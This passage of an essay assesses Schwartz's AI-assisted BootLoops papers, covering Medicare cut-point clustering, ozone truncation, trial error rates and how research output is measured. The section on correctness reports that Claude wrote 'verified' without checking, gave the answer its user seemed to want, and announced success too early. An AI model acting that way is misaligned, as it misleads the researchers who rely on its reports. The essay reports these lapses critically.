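Schwartz calls this kind of recalculation an audit. A program called Recount starts from the publication's inputs and repeats every step in exact fractions, so its own rounding cannot cause a disagreement with the published number. Schwartz then puts that number in one of four classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | The scores are 2 and 4, and the report prints 3 |
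| Determined only under unstated conventions | The scores are 2 and 3, and the report prints 3, which is right only if halves round up |
| Undetermined | The report gives the scores only after rounding, as 2 and 3, so the true average could be anywhere from 2 to 3 |
| Impossible to examine | The report gives no scores |

When the recalculation disagrees with the published value, Schwartz gives the rule he applied, the step where the difference arises and its size. None of the classes is called "wrong", which makes sense because a disagreement may come from a mistake, a deliberate choice or a convention that never affects a decision.

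The economics project started from the original authors' programs, so a mistake in the code could go undetected. Recalculating from the written rule avoids that problem, but only if the auditor understands the rule correctly.

### The best way to group five scores

Many Americans receive their Medicare benefits through private insurance plans, known as Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, gives each plan one to five stars. It awards stars on individual measures, such as the share of members screened for colorectal cancer, and the overall rating is a weighted average of these, as *Evolutionary Clustering via Message Passing* (2019) explains. Plans with at least four stars earn bonuses, which came to more than $11.8 billion in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Do MA Star Ratings incentivize consistent quality performance?*

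The cut points, the scores a plan needs for each extra star, come from grouping plans with similar scores. A plan's stars therefore depend partly on other plans' scores, as the actuarial consultancy Wakely explains in *2025 Star Rating Cut Point Changes* (2024).

A common way to judge a grouping is to square each score's distance from its group's average and add up the squares. The best grouping has the smallest total. Five plans with scores of 60, 62, 70, 71 and 90 can be split into three groups in six ways, if each group must contain consecutive scores.

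| Grouping | Total squared deviation |
|---|---|
| 60 / 62 / 70, 71, 90 | 254 |
| 60 / 62, 70 / 71, 90 | 212.5 |
| 60 / 62, 70, 71 / 90 | 48.7 |
| 60, 62 / 70 / 71, 90 | 182.5 |
| 60, 62 / 70, 71 / 90 | 2.5 |
| 60, 62, 70 / 71 / 90 | 56 |

With hundreds of plans, nobody would list every grouping, so programs often use a shortcut such as k-means. It starts with guessed group averages, assigns each score to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until no score changes group. Suppose the starting averages are 60, 62 and 70. The scores 70, 71 and 90 all join the last group, whose average becomes 77. The score 70 is now 7 points from that average and 8 from the group at 62, so it stays in the last group. No other score moves either, so the program stops with a sum of squared distances of 254, about a hundred times the minimum.

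Walter Fisher's 1958 method cannot get stuck like this, because it takes every possible grouping into account. Let $D(j,b)$ be the smallest total for the first $b$ scores in $j$ groups, and let $w(a,b)$ be the squared deviation of a single group that runs from score $a+1$ to score $b$. Then

$$D(j,b)=\min_a\,\bigl[D(j-1,a)+w(a,b)\bigr].$$

In the example, the top group must be 90 alone, 71 and 90, or 70, 71 and 90. With the lower scores arranged in the best way, the totals are 2.5, 182.5 and 254, so 90 belongs on its own. The program has already found the best arrangement of the lower scores for each case, and reuses it.

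This technique is called dynamic programming. There are about 2.6 billion ways to divide 500 plans into five groups, but the program needs only about a million steps. Researchers in other fields already use it for similar problems. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) applies it to insurance tariffs, and *Available Guardrails* (2026) proves that it finds the best grouping in a machine-learning problem.

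### What CMS does instead

For most measures, CMS uses hierarchical clustering. The program starts with each score in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total. This finds the best grouping of the five scores above, but it can fail elsewhere because it never undoes a merger. With scores of 60, 63, 65 and 68 and two groups, it first joins 63 and 65, the closest pair. It then adds either 60 or 68 to that pair, which gives a total of 12.7. Pairing 60 with 63 and 65 with 68 would give 9.

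According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, CMS removes extreme scores before clustering. It then divides the remaining scores at random into ten parts, clusters ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the ten sets of cut points, a method called "mean resampling". Finally, a "guardrail" stops most cut points from moving more than five percentage points in a year. Winters and Tritt (2025), in *Pointing the Way*, attribute the record cut points for 2026 partly to the guardrails and the removal of extreme scores, and partly to real improvement by the plans.

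A published cut point can therefore differ from Fisher's optimum even if every clustering run finds the best grouping. To find out how much of the difference comes from the clustering, an audit has to repeat the whole procedure, including the random division into ten parts. Applying Fisher's method to the raw scores alone would not separate the effect of the clustering from the other causes.

An earlier recalculation had a similar problem. Health Watch (2018), a publication of the Society of Actuaries, compared cut points from CMS's clustering program with the official ones for colorectal cancer screening. The program produced a four-star threshold of 74 percent, while CMS had published 72. A plan that screened 73 percent of its members would therefore get four stars under the official threshold but three under the program's. The article attributes such differences to adjustments that CMS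 does not make public. In Schwartz's scheme, a cut point like this would be undetermined by what was published.

### A missed optimum is not always an error

The regulation's goal is to make plans within a star category as similar as possible and the categories as different as possible. It also specifies the procedure, hierarchical clustering with mean resampling. If CMS follows that procedure and misses the smallest total, it has still obeyed the rule. The discrepancy then comes from a policy choice, and Schwartz's paper is an argument for changing the procedure rather than proof that CMS miscalculated.

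CMS made a real mistake in its separate ratings for hospitals. According to an online critique, *cms star ratings*, the agency's partners ran k-means for only one round because they had left the software's settings at their defaults. The results then depended on the order of the hospitals in the file, which has nothing to do with their quality. Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* (2018) reports that a 2018 analysis by Rush University Medical Center in Chicago also concluded that CMS had miscalculated the ratings. *cms star reply*, by the same writer as the critique, reports that CMS later asked for public comments in a document that acknowledged the problems.

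That author also objected to using k-means at all, because hospital scores have no natural breaks. The same objection applies to Fisher's method. It always finds the smallest total, but if no real gap divides three-star from four-star hospitals, a cut point will still separate two hospitals of almost equal quality.

Many changes to cut points would not change the overall ratings. Suppose a plan's rating is the average of 30 equally weighted measures, rounded to the nearest half star. One extra star on one measure raises the average by 0.033. A plan at 3.73 would move to 3.76, which rounds to four stars and brings a bonus, while a plan at 3.60 would stay at three and a half. The number of changed cut points could therefore far exceed the number of plans whose payments change.

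Insurers already go to court over these ratings. In June 2026, after losing a case to the insurer Clover Health, CMS recalculated the 2026 ratings and let plans keep any increase. Average ratings barely changed except for Clover's (Pifer Parduhn, *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss*, 2026). Two other insurers, SCAN Health Plan and Alignment Healthcare, sued in July because CMS would not extend the method it had used for Clover to the whole industry (Pifer Parduhn, *‘The system is undeniably broken’*, 2026). Later that month, CMS appealed the Clover ruling (Halleman, *CMS appeals Clover MA stars lawsuit*, 2026).

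These lawsuits began before Schwartz published his paper, but because of them, a proven difference between CMS's cut points and the best ones could interest insurers' lawyers as well as statisticians. Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) puts the Medicare payments at stake in the billions of dollars. The system may also change soon, since in November CMS proposed a $100 billion cut to star-ratings payments, according to Pifer Parduhn's *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (2026).

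### Seventy parts per billion

The ozone paper deals with a simpler rule. The United States limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, but a monitoring site can exceed that on some days and still meet the standard. Officials take the highest eight-hour average for each day, find the fourth-highest of these daily values in each year, and average the results over three years. This three-year average decides whether an area passes. The Environmental Protection Agency calls such a statistic the "form" of the standard (EPA 2003).

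If the yearly values are 71, 70 and 71, their average is 70.67. The regulation requires truncation, which drops the digits after the decimal point and leaves 70, so the site passes. Rounding would give 71, and the site would fail.

The yearly values are whole numbers, so their three-year average always ends in .00, .33 or .67. Near the limit, the choice of rule in this last step matters only when the three values add up to 212, because a total of 211 passes and a total of 213 fails under either rule. This sharply limits how many sites can change status because of the last step alone.

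Earlier steps discard digits too. Seven hourly readings of 71 and one of 70 average 70.875, which is truncated to 70. The hourly readings themselves have already been truncated to whole parts per billion. At most, the three steps together remove about 2.5 parts per billion, so a site could pass with an untruncated figure of about 72.5. Schwartz repeats the whole calculation from the public monitoring data, which is the right test because looking only at the final average would miss most of the effect.

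Exact arithmetic has a small advantage here because truncation can turn a tiny rounding error into a whole unit. If an average is exactly 71 but a program stores it as 70.99999999999999, truncation gives 70, and a site that should fail passes. Recount avoids this by using fractions. A careful programmer could also avoid it by working in whole parts per billion, so the calculation does not require an advanced method.

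The truncation is a policy choice, because it is part of the regulation. EPA (2008) revised the ozone standard and the rules for handling the data in the same decision. The previous convention was much more lenient than the current one. The limit was 0.08 parts per million and officials rounded to two decimal places, so a site at 84 parts per billion could pass.

California's state limit for eight-hour ozone is 0.070 parts per million, the same as the federal one, but the California Air Resources Board generally rounds instead of truncating. Federal rules for several other pollutants also use rounding, according to a table from Iowa DNR, the state's environmental agency. For coarse particles, officials round the daily value to the nearest 10 micrograms per cubic metre, so 154 counts as meeting a limit of 150. Rounding is therefore not always stricter than truncation, because the size of the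 final unit also matters.

Some leniency is arguably justified. The statistic is based on the worst days of the year, and some days are among the worst partly because the instrument happened to read high. This pushes the result upward, and truncation compensates for it. But the amount truncation removes depends on the dropped digits, not on the size of the measurement error. A regulator could instead estimate the error and set the limit accordingly.

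### How often a trial gives the wrong answer

A phase II clinical trial tests whether a treatment looks promising enough for a larger study. The trial's type I error rate is the probability of declaring success when the treatment is no better than the existing one, and its power is the probability of doing so when the treatment works as well as the researchers hope. Regulators and doctors want to know both probabilities before the first patient enrols.

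These probabilities are harder to calculate for an adaptive trial, whose design can change as results come in. Researchers usually simulate a few thousand trials and count how many succeed. Schwartz points out that the rule for success is often simple enough that a finite sum or an integral over a few variables can replace the simulation.

Suppose the existing treatment helps 20 percent of patients. A Bayesian trial of a new one declares success if there is at least a 95 percent probability that its response rate $p$ is above 20 percent, with every rate equally likely beforehand. The researchers check after ten patients and, if the trial continues, again after twenty. If four of the first ten respond, the probability is

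$$\frac{\int_{0.2}^1p^4(1-p)^6\,dp}{\int_0^1p^4(1-p)^6\,dp}=0.9496,$$

which is just too low. Five responses give 0.988, so the trial stops early for success at five or more. After twenty patients, the rule requires seven.

Let $X$ be the number of responses among the first ten patients and $Y$ the number among the next ten. If the new treatment is no better than the old one, the type I error rate is

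$$P(X\ge5)+\sum_{x=0}^4P(X=x)\,P(Y\ge7-x)=0.097.$$

The 95 percent in the rule measures something other than the type I error, so it does not limit that error to 5 percent. If the treatment really helps 40 percent of patients, the same sum gives a power of 76 percent.

Suppose a protocol requires a type I error rate below 10 percent. This design meets the requirement, with a rate of 9.7 percent. But a simulation of 5,000 trials has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so roughly one simulation in four would put the rate above 10 percent through sampling error alone, making the design appear to fail. A million simulated trials would be enough to show that it passes.

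Errors in the calculation inside the rule are more dangerous. A program that estimates the 0.9496 from 10,000 random draws has about a 43 percent chance of getting 0.95 or more, in which case it would stop the trial for success after four responses instead of five. If the program made this mistake consistently, the type I error rate would rise from 9.7 to 15.7 percent. Simulating more trials with the same faulty rule would estimate the 15.7 percent more precisely but would not show that the rule was wrong.

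Most programs would calculate this integral directly, since it is a Beta integral, a standard type. Trials that track several outcomes lead to more complicated Dirichlet integrals, where a proven error limit from ball arithmetic is more useful. Statisticians have used exact sums for simple two-stage trials since the 1980s. The question for Schwartz's paper is how many published adaptive designs are small enough to calculate exactly but complicated enough that their designers relied on simulation.

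The audit classes also apply to trials. Readers may be unable to reproduce a simulated error rate exactly unless the researchers publish their program and the starting value of its random number generator. A difference between the simulated and exact rates is harmless if both are comfortably below the limit. It matters more when a design was chosen because its simulated rate fell just below the limit, since researchers who try many designs and keep the ones that pass will tend to select those whose simulated rates came out too low by chance.

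## What 36 papers in three months measures

The figure of 36 depends partly on how Schwartz and his coauthors divided their work. The economics project reran the code behind thousands of articles and counts as one paper, while the work on exact evidence for evolutionary trees produced two, one on the method and one on the software. People could take the figure as a measure of how fast the team worked, how often it was right, how much the results matter to the fields concerned, or how many new ideas it had. There is good evidence about the team's speed, but much weaker evidence about the other three.

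### Speed

In the collider experiment, Schwartz found that Claude did a standard cross-check in about five minutes. The same check might take a student two weeks, roughly a thousand times as much working time. The whole paper took two weeks instead of a year, which is only about 26 times faster. Much of the remaining time went into Schwartz's own reading and checking, which Claude could not speed up.

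Each of the October papers could have taken as long as that one. If a paper takes two weeks, finishing 36 in thirteen weeks means having five or six in progress at a time. This is easy for software, because several agents can run at once, but harder for the person who reads the results. Even at sixty hours a week, Schwartz had about 22 hours per paper, including the time needed to build the toolkit and sort through 400 candidate problems. His coauthors shared the reading on some papers, but he wrote many of them alone.

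According to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the political scientist Andy Hall suggested that Claude Code would let a single academic write "thousands of empirical papers" a year, especially survey experiments and experiments on language models. If Hall is even roughly right, paper counts will soon be nearly useless for measuring a researcher's work.

### Correctness

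The Feynman integrals have the best evidence of correctness. All 15 formulas that other physicists had already published agreed with Schwartz's. These matches alone would not be conclusive, because even if one formula in six were wrong, 15 in a row would still be correct about 6 percent of the time. But each of the 15 new formulas also passed its own thirty-digit test, which is much stronger evidence.

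None of this carries over to a paper on Medicare or the Voynich manuscript, where the most likely error is a wrong assumption at the start. Agents can also be poor at finding their own mistakes. In the first experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.5, Schwartz noticed that Claude wrote "verified" when it had not checked, stopped looking once it had found one error, and under pressure gave him the answer he seemed to want. The models have improved since, but WATTBA reports that Schwartz also found Claude too quick to announce success in the later project.

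All 36 papers are preprints that still have to go through peer review, according to WATTBA, and the team is still checking some of them. Peer review will help, but referees rarely repeat a whole calculation and can miss a lot. The economics project's workflow flagged discrepancies in 78 percent of the published articles it examined or in their appendices, though many of these may be trivial. It would be unfair to expect the BootLoops papers to be free of errors when the published literature is not.

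An independent audit would be more informative. Suppose specialists picked ten of the 36 papers at random, rebuilt each calculation from the original question, and found nothing seriously wrong. They could then be 95 percent confident that at most eight of the 36 are seriously wrong. To show that nearly all the papers are right, they would have to check most of them. The code is public, so anyone can start an audit.

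### Importance to the receiving fields

Whether specialists care about a result is harder to measure, and few outsiders have commented publicly on the papers. O'Dwyer's prediction that ecologists would shrug is still the bluntest comment, but he and Desai both joined the project. When a busy scientist decides to spend months on a problem, that is a good sign that the problem is worth something. It is weaker evidence about the whole collection, because we don't know about the specialists who declined to join or never replied.

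Georgia Channing's remark about physicists and linguistics explains why transfers between fields are rare, but it isn't evidence that linguists needed this one. News coverage isn't evidence that a field needed the work either, because a physicist who writes about sunspots, Shakespeare and Medicare in one summer is newsworthy even if none of the results changes its field.

The collider paper offers an example of better evidence. In March, about three months after he began the work, Schwartz wrote that other physicists were reading and using the paper, and that a follow-up project was comparing its predictions with experimental data. This is his own account, but others can confirm it. For the October papers, comparable evidence would be an ecologist using the forest model on another forest, or a geneticist correcting a program after comparing it with the exact spectra. Two months after publication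 is very early to expect either, and citations take even longer.

### The convex hull

Schwartz gives a general argument for why such transfers should be valuable. He writes that BootLoops makes it possible to "fill in the convex hull of humanity's scientific corpus". In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. Here the points represent what each field already knows, and the area between them represents combinations of a method from one field with a question from another.

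The picture adds to the original case for BootLoops by suggesting that most combinations of fields are probably unexplored, since there are far more combinations than fields. There are $18\times17=306$ ways to carry a method from one of the 18 fields to another, and 36 papers could have tried at most 12 percent of these. The true share must be much smaller, because so many of the papers take their methods from particle physics or numerical analysis.

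Looking for unread combinations is an older idea than language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while another described problems with similar blood properties in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. Almost nobody had connected the two. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it did for one form of the syndrome. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

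Swanson's case supports Schwartz, but it also shows that a mathematical transfer leaves out empirical testing. The two literatures only suggested that fish oil might work, and researchers needed a trial with patients to find out. An exact formula for Bayesian evidence can be correct without a trial, but researchers still have to find out whether they can learn anything about real species from it.

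A combination can also be unexplored because it is worthless. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn tested how often AI-made combinations interest scientists. Their system, SciMuse, built a network of scientific concepts from 58 million papers and used a language model to turn pairs of concepts into research proposals. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these proposals and found about a quarter of them interesting. That share is encouraging because the system produces ideas at almost no cost, but an interesting proposal can still fail. SciMuse had also tailored the proposals to the group leaders' own research, so the share would probably be lower for arbitrary combinations.

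In a related study limited to materials science, Marwitz and colleagues extracted concepts from more than 200,000 abstracts and trained a model to predict which new pairs of concepts might lead to discoveries. According to 3DMM2O, a German research cluster, specialists found a significant proportion of the suggestions interesting. Both studies suggest that models can find promising pairs, but neither measures what happens after someone spends a year working on one.

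In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, looking for pairs of journals that are rarely cited together. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited, at about twice the average rate. Unusual pairs alone raised the odds much less. An unusual method was not enough in BootLoops either, and O'Dwyer and Desai each had to replace the original question.

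Those replacements are also the main difficulty for the convex-hull argument, because the hull contains only combinations of what is already known. If nobody has written down the best questions, a model that has read everything will not find them by combining what it has read. Schwartz could answer that O'Dwyer's question, how much of a forest's change remains after subtracting chance, is ordinary for an ecologist, so a better model might have proposed it. Two cases can't settle this, but it would help to ask a model for alternative questions before a specialist sees the project, then have other specialists rank the model's questions and the specialist's without knowing who proposed each.

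### New ideas

The 36 papers are weak evidence about whether AI can invent methods, because no single method in the toolkit is new. Schwartz says he is not trying to push knowledge outward in one direction. Combining old methods can still give new results, and in mathematics it often does, so the inside of the hull is more interesting than the geometric picture suggests. For example, the proof that the general Watson integral has no formula of the expected kind uses established algebra, but the theorem is new.

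The papers don't show the limit of what models can do either. In September 2026, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel pointed to that month's progress in mathematics, including the news that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Schwartz chose to have BootLoops avoid problems that need a deep new idea, and a project with a different aim might have used the same model to look for one.

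### Four hundred candidates

Schwartz picked problems that suited Claude, so we can't infer much from the number of papers about how Claude would do on problems somebody else picked. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know what happened to the other 364 or so candidates. The rate would be 90% if the team seriously attempted only 40 problems, but 9% if it attempted all 400. The project would be much easier to judge if we had a list of which candidates Schwartz dismissed at a glance, which ones Claude tried and failed to solve, and which ones it solved with results that interested nobody.

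In March, Schwartz complained about this practice in systems that aim to do research autonomously. He said their successes seemed forced because the developers "run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting". A milder form of the same complaint applies to his narrowing of 400 candidates to 36 papers, but for at least some of the papers he asked specialists which results were interesting.

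Selection can also raise the share of wrong results. Suppose that 30 of 400 candidates contain something interesting and that Claude finds all 30. Suppose also that mistakes make 3 percent of the other 370, or about 11, look interesting. If the team writes up everything that looks interesting, 11 of its 41 papers, or 27 percent, will be wrong. The checks in BootLoops should catch faulty arithmetic but not a misunderstood data set, which is worth suspecting when a result in an unfamiliar field is surprising.

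Choosing problems because they suit a new tool is sensible in itself, and other researchers are drawing up similar lists. Breen (2026) gives a historian's version in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, asking whether specialists have already identified the problem, whether the data are digitized and accessible, whether the problem suits the models' strengths, whether custom code would help, and, most importantly, whether anyone could clearly prove or disprove a solution.

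The BootLoops projects vary widely in how well they meet this standard. Feynman integrals meet every condition, and the database of stress rules meets most. The question of how the Voynich manuscript came to exist does badly on the last condition, because a statistical model can fail on the withheld pages but can hardly be proved right.

The set of suitable problems is also growing. Breen tried GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the spread of alchemical knowledge and on seventeenth-century coded letters, and now expects that groups of historians working with such models would make many advances. Breen did not think so a year earlier. The success rate of a project like BootLoops therefore depends on when it is run as well as how it is designed. A repeat in 2027 with the same 400 candidates would probably finish more of them.

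### Depth in one field

A problem set by an outsider avoids part of the selection effect. In the summer of 2026, von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem in the branch of theoretical physics where he used to work. Physicists knew in principle how to solve it, but the amount of computation seemed to put it out of reach. He chose a computational problem because its difficulty is easier to judge in advance, whereas nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude met the challenge about a month later with a nine-loop amplitude. An amplitude determines the probability of a particle process.

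The theory in question, N=4 super-Yang-Mills, is so symmetric that physicists can often build its amplitudes by the kind of bootstrap that Schwartz uses. Lance Dixon, James Drummond and Johannes Henn did this at three loops in 2011. The trouble is how fast the general formula grows. An amplitude with $L$ loops has weight $2L$, and its building blocks are strings of $2L$ letters. For collisions that involve six particles there are nine letters, which gives

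$$9^6\approx530{,}000\ \text{strings at three loops},\qquad 9^{18}\approx1.5\times10^{17}\ \text{at nine}.$$

Physicists never write out all of these, because the constraints remove nearly all of them. Each further loop is still a large step, and if the problem is too hard, there is no easier one in another field to turn to.

This makes the nine-loop result better evidence of technical ability than any single transfer in the BootLoops collection. An expert chose the target before the attempt, and the result is either right or wrong. But von Hippel announced only one challenge, and a company that tries and fails has no reason to say so. He also chose a problem whose difficulty lies in computation, which is what current models do best. The result shows that Claude can push a known calculation further than people expected, but not how well Claude chooses what to calculate. The BootLoops collection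 is broader and shallower, but it is better evidence of how well Claude chooses, and its record is mixed.

### More papers and narrower science

BootLoops is one project, led by an unusually skilled user. Larger studies can show what happens when ordinary researchers adopt AI, though most of their data come from earlier, weaker tools.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied more than two million preprints from 2018 to 2024 in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They built a detector by comparing text from before 2023 with text written by AI, then used it to find when each author began using a language model. Authors who used one posted about a third more papers on a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. The increase was largest for researchers in Asia, who may have gained most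 from help with English.

Their result on quality is more relevant here. Complex writing was associated with a higher chance of journal publication in papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance in papers with them. Readers have long treated polished writing as a rough sign of careful work, and it no longer is one. Schwartz learned the same thing from Claude's first professional-looking draft. A biologist who receives a fluent preprint from a physicist now has to check the substance, which takes much longer than noticing bad prose.

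A study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) covers a longer period and a wider range of tools. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, including older kinds of machine learning, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.63 percent smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

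A summary quoted by the political scientist Dave Karpf emphasizes that these are associations. Ambitious researchers with large teams might adopt AI early and would have published more anyway. But a plausible mechanism for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is a lot of data, so researchers who use it tend to work on the same topics.

BootLoops covers about 18 fields and aims to increase the exchange between them, which Hao and colleagues found declining. Science could still become narrower in a different way. The goal of almost every BootLoops project is something a computer can calculate from existing data, whether the subject is trees, genes or hospitals. If many researchers chose their questions like this, each field would gain calculations and perhaps lose fieldwork, experiments and questions that are still too vague to compute. A count of fields or topics would not show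 that change. The changes O'Dwyer and Desai made are a reason for some optimism, because the two used the toolkit on questions from their own fields.

Counting papers also leaves out research that never became a paper. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions with Claude to find out how use varies among fields and tasks, and how it relates to what the model can do. A session leaves a record even if the researcher soon abandons the idea, so this data could include the failed attempts that lists of publications omit. But the sessions measure demand, and a researcher may use Claude heavily for a task because it does the task well or because the task is tedious and nobody else will do it. Anthropic is also studying its own product, which matters more for its interpretation of the sessions than for its count of them.

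### Shadow evaluations

A shadow evaluation is a more direct way to measure the value of an agent's research. Scientists give the agent a question they are working on themselves, then judge what it produces. They know the question well enough to tell a real advance from a fluent restatement. Because they have not published their work, the answer cannot be in the model's training data. Most importantly, they chose the question because they wanted to know the answer, so the evaluation does not depend on an outsider's guess about what their field needs.

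For BootLoops, this would mean asking ecologists, geneticists and linguists for unpublished questions and reporting every result, including failures. Half the attempts could use the same model without the toolkit, which would also show how much the programs contribute. The test would need a fairly large number of questions, because an agent that succeeded on 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 27 to 73 percent.

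The judges' work would need checking too. Authors who have spent two years on a problem may dismiss an approach that differs from theirs, or be too generous to an agent that confirmed their findings. A second specialist who sees both pieces of work without knowing which is which could correct for this. A shadow evaluation would still not test the ability the BootLoops project depended on most, which is deciding what to ask. The scientists have already done that hard part. To test it, the agent would have to propose the questions, and the specialists would have to decide, before seeing any answers, which ones they would spend a year on.
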